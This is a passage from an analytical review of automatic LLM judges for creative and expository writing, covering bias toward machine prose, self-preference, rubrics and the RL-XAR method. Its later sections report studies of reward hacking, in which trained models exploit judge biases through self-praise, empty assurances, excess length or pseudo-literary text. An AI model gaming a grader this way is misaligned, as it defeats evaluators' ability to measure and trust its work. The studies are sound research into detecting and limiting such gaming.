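In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human and automatic ratings of the same 200 stories. They took 100 at random from a collection of Reddit users' responses to writing prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each from other prompts in the collection. A group of 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing who had written them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories, rated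 the same qualities one at a time.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
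| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

The readers found little difference, rating the AI stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them it gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5, so those scores can't be used to rank the five models.

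Averaged over the 11 qualities, the judge scored the AI stories 0.40 points higher than the human stories, and the readers scored them 0.14 points higher. The evidence of bias is much stronger for some qualities than for others. For novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' was 0.15. For creativity, the gaps were almost the same (0.10 and 0.11), and the judge's was statistically significant only because its scores barely varied. The judge's preference on creativity may be larger than 0.10, but these scores can't show it because the human stories averaged 4.90, near the top of the scale.

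Tutone and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the human-written stories as the readers did. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity, 0.01 for surprise and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11. Without ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers agreed on which of two stories was more creative about 62% of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average and other readers might have ordered the stories differently.

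Simple statistical measures did no better. Most correlations between the seven measures and the readers' ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't already appear on the web, correlated at 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

The comparison between human and AI stories has some weaknesses. The two sets answered different prompts, and only the models were told to write 200 to 500 words. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read in Italian was therefore comparing machine prose with machine prose, which could have hidden a difference between the originals. The usefulness scores are also doubtful because they depend on how well a story answers its prompt, which the judge's instructions didn't include.

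Tutone and colleagues chose Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, because it was open and affordable to run. Testing one judge with one set of instructions is enough to show that this bias can occur, but not how large it would be in a newer or stronger judge.

### Literature reviews that experts and the judge ranked differently

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), readers clearly preferred human drafts, and the automatic judge reversed that preference. The researchers recruited 105 people who had written papers about AI and had them compare anonymous drafts of literature reviews in their own fields. Across roughly 3,000 judgements, the human drafts ranked first on overall usefulness, with an Elo score of 1669. GPT-5.2 ranked highest of the nine AI systems, with 1449. By the usual Elo formula, a human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time.

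Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then judged 500 of the comparisons. Its choices gave GPT-5.2 a score of 2490 and the human drafts 310. Taken literally, these scores mean that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2 about four times in a million. That rate is too low to establish with 500 comparisons, so the order is more informative than the scores.

The experts ranked the human drafts first out of ten, but the judge ranked them eighth. For the nine AI systems alone, the judge's order nearly matched the experts', with a rank correlation of 0.97 calculated from the published scores. Adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64, and Zhao and colleagues report 0.467. An evaluator who had tested this judge only on machine drafts would have had good reason to trust it and would have missed its failure on human drafts.

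Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge mistook fluency for quality, but they didn't test this separately. Unlike the judge, the experts could also look up the cited papers, and their guidelines warned them not to reward fluent prose or generic suggestions for future research. The judge's prompt contained the same questions without those warnings.

Other models did better with no extra help. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the extreme result for human drafts may be partly specific to Qwen.

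### Do judges recognise and favour their own writing?

The best-known explanation for results like these is that models recognise their own text and prefer it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment and three others with an additional control.

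Researchers tested whether judges favour their own answers by looking at cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer, which was also worse than the rival's. A judge that favours itself should vote for its own worse answer more often than for the replacement. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own worse summary a 47% chance of winning on average, and another model's a 70% chance. It had trouble spotting the worse summary, but it wasn't favouring its own.

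Across all four experiments (37,448 comparisons), only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. The remainder was still large for some judges. Gemma 2 9B favoured its own worse answers to general instructions 23 points more than other models' worse answers. On tasks without a correct answer, though, Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to decide which answer was worse. This method therefore can't detect a bias towards machine prose if all models share it.

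Żatuchin's judges strongly preferred machine text to human text, but had hardly any extra preference for their own. The same five models wrote product descriptions and judged them. A judge chose its own description over a person's 78.8% of the time, and another model's over a person's 77.5% of the time. Across product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries combined, the bonus for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. This design had a 97% chance of detecting a bonus of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely.

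*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference without using prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated all the selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above the others, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, and 0.18 points with them.

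Labels had a much larger effect. Calling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. Selections have no sentences for a judge to recognise, so the experiment can't rule out self-preference in essays. But it shows that an evaluation prompt should never identify the writer of a text.

A smaller preference for related models seems to be real. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare answers by other models from those families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than other answers, but part of that gap reflects quality, since Qwen's answers were the best of the four and the other judges favoured them too. To separate bias from quality, the study compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen answers won 62.0%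 of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, a difference of about 7.6 points.

The bias averaged 6.7 points across the four families, and adding human preferences to the analysis didn't reduce it. The prompts were general chat requests, not writing tasks, but a bias of this size could easily change the order of two closely matched models. It is far too small to explain why judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

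### Do judges prefer predictable text?

A judge might also favour text that it finds easy to predict. This could explain a shared preference for machine prose, because models tend to find one another's writing predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P)

P is the probability that a model gives to each next word, or piece of a word, in the text. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave each one a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

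In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families. Taking predictability into account reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove predictability caused the preference, since something else about the answers could have made them both predictable and good.

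The same doubt applies to the Reddit stories. The judge gave less predictable stories lower marks for all 11 qualities, even novelty and originality, though a novel story ought to be harder to predict. But the human readers also rated less predictable stories slightly lower on nearly every quality. Unpredictable prose is sometimes just confusing, and a judge is right to mark it down for that.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training gives judges this preference. They took two families of small models and had every version, from raw through fine-tuned to preference-tuned, both write and judge very short stories. Training made the stories more predictable to an outside model, by up to 25% in one family, but barely changed the judges' preferences. When judges were asked which story was better, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable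 one grew by even 1 percentage point, though the data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to make pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, and failed. Making a model's word choices more random did produce less predictable stories, but some of these stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

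One of their judges chose an original story over a scrambled copy 88% of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative". The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might not fail so badly, but evaluators who want to measure creativity should check that their judge at least passes this test.

Predictability also leaves some preferences unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's choices correlated only weakly with differences in perplexity (around −0.3 to −0.4). The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same. Familiarity probably explains part of judges' preference for machine prose, but nobody has yet shown how much.

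### Text order, length and polish

Text order can have a very large effect on individual verdicts. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. This is too often for simple indecision. If a judge has a favourite and picks it with probability p each time, the chance that its two verdicts conflict is

2p(1 − p)

A judge that ignores the answers and picks one position at a fixed rate will choose the same answer in both orders at most 50% of the time. The Gemma judge changed its choice on 78.8% of pairs when the order was swapped, as such a judge would if it picked its favourite position 88% of the time.

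A judge's habit of picking whichever text comes first, or second, can't favour machine prose if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders, but it can hide the judge's preference for machine prose. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in pairs where order didn't change its choice.

Length can favour machine prose if the model writes more than the person did. Many studies have found that judges prefer longer answers, but the direction varies by judge. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 12 points with the final version of one model and lowered it by about 11 points with that of the other. The researchers had cut off stories at a fixed limit, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, which may be why the second model disliked them. An evaluator has to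 measure a judge's length preference before correcting for it.

Surface polish best explains the judges' preference in the literature reviews, since fluent sentences and neat headings are easier to assess than whether a draft shows an understanding of its field. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found this pattern when GPT-4o graded an AI system's written answers to a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the human examiners', but it gave higher marks for substance and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they had noticed. Surface polish could also explain why EQ-Bench's grader favoured the overwritten story.

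There is some experimental evidence that style matters a good deal. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference as the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and a score based on other models' judgements. According to Żatuchin's summary, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This experiment compared models with each other, though, and the same test with human essays would be more useful here.

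### Which corrections work for which bias?

Each of the usual corrections deals with one source of bias and leaves the others in place.

| Source of bias | Correction | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Text order | Judge each pair in both orders | Conflicting verdicts become ties, which makes real preferences look smaller |
| Length | Compare texts of similar length, or adjust for length statistically | Can remove credit for detail that readers value |
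| The judge's own family | Use a judge from an unrelated family | Unrelated judges can still share a taste for machine prose |
| Authorship labels | Remove them | The style may still reveal that a model wrote the text |
| Polish | Rewrite both texts in one style | Removes much of what a writing test should measure |

Awuni and colleagues found a family preference of 6.7 points over all pairs, but 21.1 points in pairs where the judge's verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped. The larger figure isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs came disproportionately from the more consistent judges, but it suggests that treating conflicting verdicts as ties can hide much of a bias.

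A panel with one judge from each model family helps when models are compared with each other, because each model gets a similar amount of favouritism from its own family's judge. When the comparison includes a person's essay, that essay may be the only entry that gets no such favouritism.

Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had answered. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

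k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

With nine judges this comes to 2.18, and with any number of similar judges it would stay below 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. These were not writing tasks, but Kohli found a similar result when the judges chose the better of two answers. For the literature reviews, Qwen3-235B also agreed with another judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, more often than with the experts (75% against 61% on overall usefulness).

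Majority voting can strengthen a preference that all the judges share. Suppose nine judges each have an 80% chance of picking the model's essay in every pair, while experts pick it 40% of the time. If the judges vote independently, the majority will pick the model's essay 98% of the time. If they always agree, the majority will pick it 80% of the time. In both cases, the panel is at least as far from the experts as a single judge.

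## Can rubrics or examples of expert writing make automatic judges reliable?

Adding judges to a panel doesn't help if they all favor machine-written prose, so an evaluator might instead try to change the criteria each judge uses. If the evaluator only asks which of two emails is better, the judge has to decide what "better" means. A rubric defines it in advance with a written list of criteria. These can come from the request, from school marking standards or, in a recent method from Meta, from comparing expert writing with a model's attempts at the same text.

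### Scoring an email with a rubric

Suppose a tenant wants an email to a landlord who has twice missed an appointment to fix the boiler, and the tenant's parents arrive on the 14th. The evaluator, or a language model, derives criteria from this request and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A judge then scores a draft from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The total is the weighted average of the scores s, using the weights w:

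total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

In this invented example, draft A beats draft B by 0.2 points.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a repair by the 14th | 0.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Sounds firm but polite | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Mentions both missed appointments | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Is short enough to read on a phone | 0.1 | 9 | 8 |
| Total | | 7.9 | 7.7 |

If the evaluator swaps the two largest weights, draft B wins by 7.9 to 7.6. A tenant worried about parents in a cold flat might prefer the original weights, while one hoping to renew the lease might prefer the swapped ones. A rubric makes it easy to see why a draft won, but the weights are still a matter of taste.

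### Who chooses the criteria?

In *WritingBench*, Wu, Mei and colleagues had Claude 3.7 write five criteria for each of 1,000 writing requests, in areas ranging from law and finance to literature and advertising. Each criterion has a description and a guide to what earns each score. The judge scores a text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the final score is the unweighted average. To make scoring cheaper, the researchers also trained a small "critic" model on about 155,000 of Claude's scores.

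This method agreed with human readers 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two methods with fixed criteria. The difference seems plausible, because a criterion such as correct use of last quarter's figures matters for a financial report but not for a bedtime story.

Wu and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer 24,000 requests, then trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the half that the critic scored highest. Qwen's WritingBench score rose from 5.64 to 7.44, above GPT-4o's 6.81. But the same critic also marked the test. R1 itself scored 7.70, so Qwen might have gained nearly as much by training on R1's answers without any selection. The trained model also improved on a second benchmark, which makes the gain more believable but doesn't show that the selection caused it.

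*EssayBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six criteria for each of four genres of Chinese school essay. The criteria for an argumentative essay are its argument, evidence, methods of argument, logical development, expression and conclusion. More advanced criteria have more weight, which triples with each step up in level. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the rankings had a correlation of 0.816 with human rankings. The weights made little difference, as the correlation was 0.803 without them. A general scoring method for Chinese writing had a correlation of 0.749.

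*HoWToBench* arranges its criteria as a tree. The overall score branches into content, format and general impression. Content splits into coherence, logic, richness, and the opening and ending, while format includes structure and paragraphing. For each task, a language model fixes the weights within each branch. The researchers used this design because they had seen that weights can change between runs when a judge chooses criteria, scores a text and combines the scores all at once. The tree's scores correlated with human scores at 0.93, the highest of these results.

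### How can a judge with a high correlation choose badly?

The 0.93 in *HoWToBench* is a correlation between average scores for nine models, each of which wrote 221 texts that people rated. Averaging hides a judge's errors on individual texts. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in its average over 221 texts is only about 0.07 points, so it can easily rank two models whose writing differs by half a point. Given just one text from each model, with the same half-point difference in quality, it would pick the better one only 64% of the time.

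The correlation of 0.93 is also based on only nine models, so its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.99. Plain averaging of the criteria gave 0.89, so there is little evidence that the tree's weights help. Even BLEU-1, which measures how many of a text's words also appear in a human reference text, reached 0.75. On tasks that involved filling gaps in an existing text, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.87 for the tree. Few people would trust a count of shared words to choose between two eulogies, so a high correlation between averages is weak evidence that a metric can choose between individual texts.

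A wide range of quality can produce the same problem without any averaging. Gao and colleagues compared seven models' essays for each prompt, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of essays and d is the difference between an essay's two ranks. Suppose a judge puts the best three essays in reverse order and ranks the other four correctly. The differences for the best three are 2, 0 and 2, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.86. This is higher than EssayBench's 0.816, even though the judge gets every pairwise comparison among the three best essays wrong.

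The EssayBench judges did much worse on close choices. The table shows how often each judge gave higher scores to the essays that human readers ranked higher.

| Judge | Best against worst | Best against middle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 57% |

The worst essays were probably easy to recognise, because the seven writers included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 51.5 and 40.5 out of 100 on the full benchmark, compared with 74.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 66% on the harder choices is a serious problem for someone deciding which of two good essays to submit. It is less of a problem for ranking models over 728 prompts, because random errors average out.

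### When the expert's own text loses

The human checks for EssayBench and HoWToBench compared machine texts only with each other. As the literature-review experiment showed, a judge can rank AI systems well and still misjudge human drafts.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested judges on expert writing. They removed one section from a well-written computer science paper, such as the abstract or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When the judge used a standard rubric instead, the model's section scored higher every time.

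This is partly because the standard rubric's instructions required criteria naming the specific claims, methods or results that a good section of that paper must convey, which turns the rubric into a checklist. A model that summarizes the whole paper in the conclusion then scores higher than an expert who deliberately left most of it out. WritingBench's criteria are also specific to each request, so they could have the same weakness if they were used to compare models with a skilled human writer.

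Li and colleagues call these results a failure of the judges, but they did not ask readers to compare the same pairs, so some of the models' sections may have been better. The experts preferred human literature reviews, which makes Li and colleagues' interpretation plausible, but that comparison used different texts and models.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Their proposed repair, RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics), assumes that the expert's text is better and searches for rubrics that agree. It works by rewriting the prompt that produces a rubric for each paper:

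1. A model uses the current prompt to write a rubric for the missing section, without seeing the expert's version.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and a model's section against the rubric. The gap is the expert's score minus the model's.
3. Another model, the optimiser, reads the average scores and the judge's reasons in each case, then rewrites the prompt to widen the gap.
4. After several rounds, the best prompt supplies the rubrics for training a writing model with reinforcement learning.
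5. The trained model writes new sections, and the process repeats until the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

The researchers first tried the rewriting steps on 13 papers, using eight to improve the prompt and five to test it. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the sections and rubrics and served as the judge. On the five test papers, the average gap began at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. That peak is the best of several rounds on only five papers, so the gap would probably be smaller on new papers. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the same learned prompt gave a gap of +1.65.

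Most of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The experts' average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, even though the rubrics were designed to favour them.

The learned rubrics reward keeping to a section's purpose, selecting material carefully and being brief. The fifth-round prompt gives 35% to 40% of the marks to "scope discipline", which means leaving out material that belongs elsewhere in the paper. This makes sense for models that would otherwise write a miniature of the whole paper, but some of the rules seem too strict. For example, an abstract loses marks for giving exact results beyond broad gains. The abstract of *EssayBench* would lose marks for reporting the correlation of 0.816, even though that figure is useful to readers.

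Even a good rubric works only with a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, applied the learned rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, it scored the model's writing above the human writing on average.

### The scores after training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on each of three tasks: writing missing sections of papers, continuing novels, and writing sections of Wikipedia articles. The expert texts for learning and testing the story rubrics came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the judge, and the expert's text always scores 10. For papers, each score is the model's lowest across three sets of rubrics, one from each round of the whole process.

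| Writer | Papers | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The trained model beat every other model on papers and stories but stayed far behind most of them on Wikipedia articles. The researchers suspect the judge they used in training was too weak for that task.

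The model's lead on papers comes from the first two sets of rubrics, which it had trained on. On the third set, it tied with Opus 5.5 at 9.6. That set isn't neutral either, because the optimiser wrote it to expose this model's remaining faults. The model's rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set is therefore better evidence of progress than its first place in the table. Stories had only one round, so the model's 8.2 is based on rubrics it had trained on, though a different judge applied them.

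In blind comparisons using papers they had written, the researchers also preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. They preferred its story continuations by 19 to 1. The untrained model tended to write mini-papers, and its stories relied on similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

Margins this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the judges were the study's own authors, who knew what the rubrics rewarded and may have recognised the untrained model by the faults they had set out to fix. Both comparisons were also against the same model before training, so they show that training improved a mid-sized model's writing, but not whether it writes as well as Opus 5.5 or the experts.

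### Does the rubric measure quality or human authorship?

RL-XAR treats the human text as the better one in every pair. This assumption is reasonable for a Nobel laureate's novel, but it will sometimes be wrong. To choose reference texts, *HoWToBench* had experts compare each of 1,302 human texts with three machine texts written for the same task. The human texts had already passed a quality filter, and the models were GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind today's best. The experts still preferred a machine text in 137 cases, or 10.5%.

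RL-XAR would count all 137 as mistakes in the rubric and try to correct them, so it couldn't reveal whether a model had begun to write better conclusions than researchers do. The demonstrator is the standard, as in tests of resemblance, although here a model can score higher than the demonstrator. The trained model scored 11.3 on the first set of paper rubrics, which could mean that it wrote better than the experts or that it had learned to score well on the rubric without writing better. In either case, RL-XAR next looks for a new rubric that scores the experts highest again.

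A rubric could also favour experts by rewarding signs of human authorship unrelated to quality, a risk already seen with the Writing Quality reward model. The optimised prompt even asks for rubrics that separate "genuinely excellent human writing from competent model completions".

Li and colleagues took several precautions against this. They told the optimiser to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It read only the judge's brief reasons, not the texts, so it couldn't easily discover, for instance, that experts use more semicolons. The researchers also tested the rubrics on papers that the optimiser hadn't used, switched to a different judge for the final scores, and ranked the paper writers by their worst result.

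Their most informative check compared human papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's writing. The human papers scored higher by 1.39 points when they were high-quality, 0.95 when medium-quality and 0.37 when low-quality. A rubric that only detected human authorship would give all three groups about the same advantage, so this one must also measure something else. But Muse Spark 1.1 seems to have supplied the quality ratings, as it did when the researchers chose their 13 "expert" papers from a pool of 400. The check therefore shows that the rubric's scores match another model's ratings of the human papers. Even the low-quality papers outscored GPT-5.6, so the rubric may still reward human authorship, unless GPT-5.6's sections really were worse.

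On the second set of paper rubrics, seven of the nine other models scored above the experts, with GPT-5.6 at 11.5 and Opus 5.5 at 11.2. If preferring machine text counts as a failure for the standard judges, it should count as one for these rubrics too. This probably happened because the optimiser wrote the rubrics to catch faults in the model from the first round of training that the other models didn't share. A rubric that favours experts over one model may therefore not favour them over another.

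A stronger test would use pairs that experts had judged blind, including some in which they preferred the machine text. Only a rubric that measured quality, rather than human authorship, would score the machine text higher in those pairs. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

### When the judge's score becomes a reward

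A judge's bias does more damage in training than in evaluation, because a model has many chances during training to produce text that exploits it. In RL-XAR, the model writes 16 versions of each text, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the judge adds half a mark whenever the model describes its text as "comprehensive", training reinforces that word as strongly as a half-mark improvement in the argument. When a model learns to exploit a bias like this, researchers call it reward hacking.

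Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by deliberately biasing a judge. They added a bonus whenever a text contained certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. In six of eight experiments, a small model learned to exploit the bonus. Its score with the bonus kept rising while its score without it stalled or fell.

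The training tasks were instruction following and health advice, but the researchers also tested the models' writing on WritingBench. The original model scored 4.5. Training it on health advice lowered the score to 4.1 with no planted bias and to 3.3 with a bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, another test with an LLM judge, a model that had learned to praise itself during instruction training scored 10.5 and one trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so an evaluator using only that test would have chosen the wrong model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same tricks.

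The same thing happens without planted biases. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the answers. In the medical experiment, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while GPT-4o mini's climbed to 72%. Constant harshness could explain why Claude's score was lower, but not why it fell while the other rose.

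Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't keep relying on the same trick. In the science experiment, ignoring about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell well below its peak, so this slows the problem but doesn't stop it.

A model can satisfy a rubric with empty assurances if the judge gives them high marks when the required content is missing. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this *vacuous credit*. In the boiler email, "I trust you will treat this with appropriate urgency" might earn marks for setting a deadline, even though the email never states one. More generally, according to a summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), models learn to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while their answers get worse overall. A stricter check can help expose this. *Reward Hacking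 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if three leading models from different families all agree, although they could still share a bias.

The RL-XAR results show signs of the same problem in writing. After the first round of training on papers, the model's score rose from 8.1 to 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but fell from 10.4 to 7.0 on the second set. Part of that fall was inevitable because the optimiser wrote the second set to find this model's faults, but the model had evidently picked up new faults while its reward was rising.

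In the story experiment, average sentence length rose from 13 words to 27, while the experts' average was 17. The rubric score still rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Li and colleagues then multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely 12 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, matched the expert's text. This brought the average sentence down to about 20 words without changing the rubric score. However, a change that improved the story could now lower the reward if it made those features less like the expert's.

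In early trials with no word limit, models wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. The researchers therefore gave each task a target length and cut the scores of sections that missed it by too much. This led the models to spend much of their reasoning counting words.

Some judges would be easy to exploit. *HoWToBench* converted 50 machine-written texts into other genres, which should lower their scores because they no longer fit the request. When the texts became poems, a judge that chose its own criteria and weights raised its average score by 0.82 points, while the tree method lowered its score by 0.62. A model trained against the first judge might learn to write poems even when the request is for another genre.

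Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, found a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT models. He began with a plain description of a man walking down a street in the rain and asked the models to rate increasingly far-fetched versions out of 10 for literary quality, The News reported. The models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). Training a writing model on ratings like these would probably make it write more nonsense.

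### Judges fitted to one reader

All these rubrics describe qualities that readers in general should value. In *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict individual experts' verdicts. They used 48 stories, each of which three experts had judged on five aspects of creativity, such as originality of form. This gave 720 yes-or-no verdicts, each with a written explanation.

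Their method measures how much an expert's explanation changes a model's estimate of the verdict. The model first estimates the verdict from the story, the question and the expert's identity, then estimates it again with the explanation in place of the identity. The difference between the two estimates is the "curiosity score". The model also learns to predict which expert wrote each explanation, which should help it learn each expert's standards. A second model then predicts the verdict from the story, the question and the curiosity score.

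The largest version, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached a kappa of 0.43 with the experts' verdicts, compared with 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuning on the verdicts and explanations. Its correlation with the verdicts was 0.61. GPT-5, which was given one example of the same expert's judgement, reached 0.24.

The fitted judge answered "yes" about 1.6 times as often as the experts did, and only 52% of its "yes" answers were right. GPT-5 answered "yes" less than half as often as the experts. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues write that GPT-5's "yes" answers were almost always wrong, but by their own figures 57% were right.

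It is less clear that the judge would work on a new story. The definition of the curiosity score requires the expert's explanation, which wouldn't exist for a story the expert hadn't read. The description of testing mentions only the story and the question, so it's unclear whether the judge also received the explanations. If it did, it had a very strong hint about each verdict.

The researchers also tested the judge on originality of thought, an aspect of creativity it hadn't been trained on, and kappa rose to 0.51. But the training data apparently included the same experts' verdicts on the same stories for the other four aspects. An expert who finds a story's form original will often find its ideas original too, so the judge could do well by memorizing which stories each expert liked. Testing it on stories that weren't in the training data would rule this out.

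Even if the method passed that test, it would take a lot of work for an ordinary user. Each expert supplied about 190 verdicts with explanations for training. Few people would mark 190 emails to train an automatic judge for later ones, when DITTO needed only four demonstrations to write emails that people preferred to GPT-4's.
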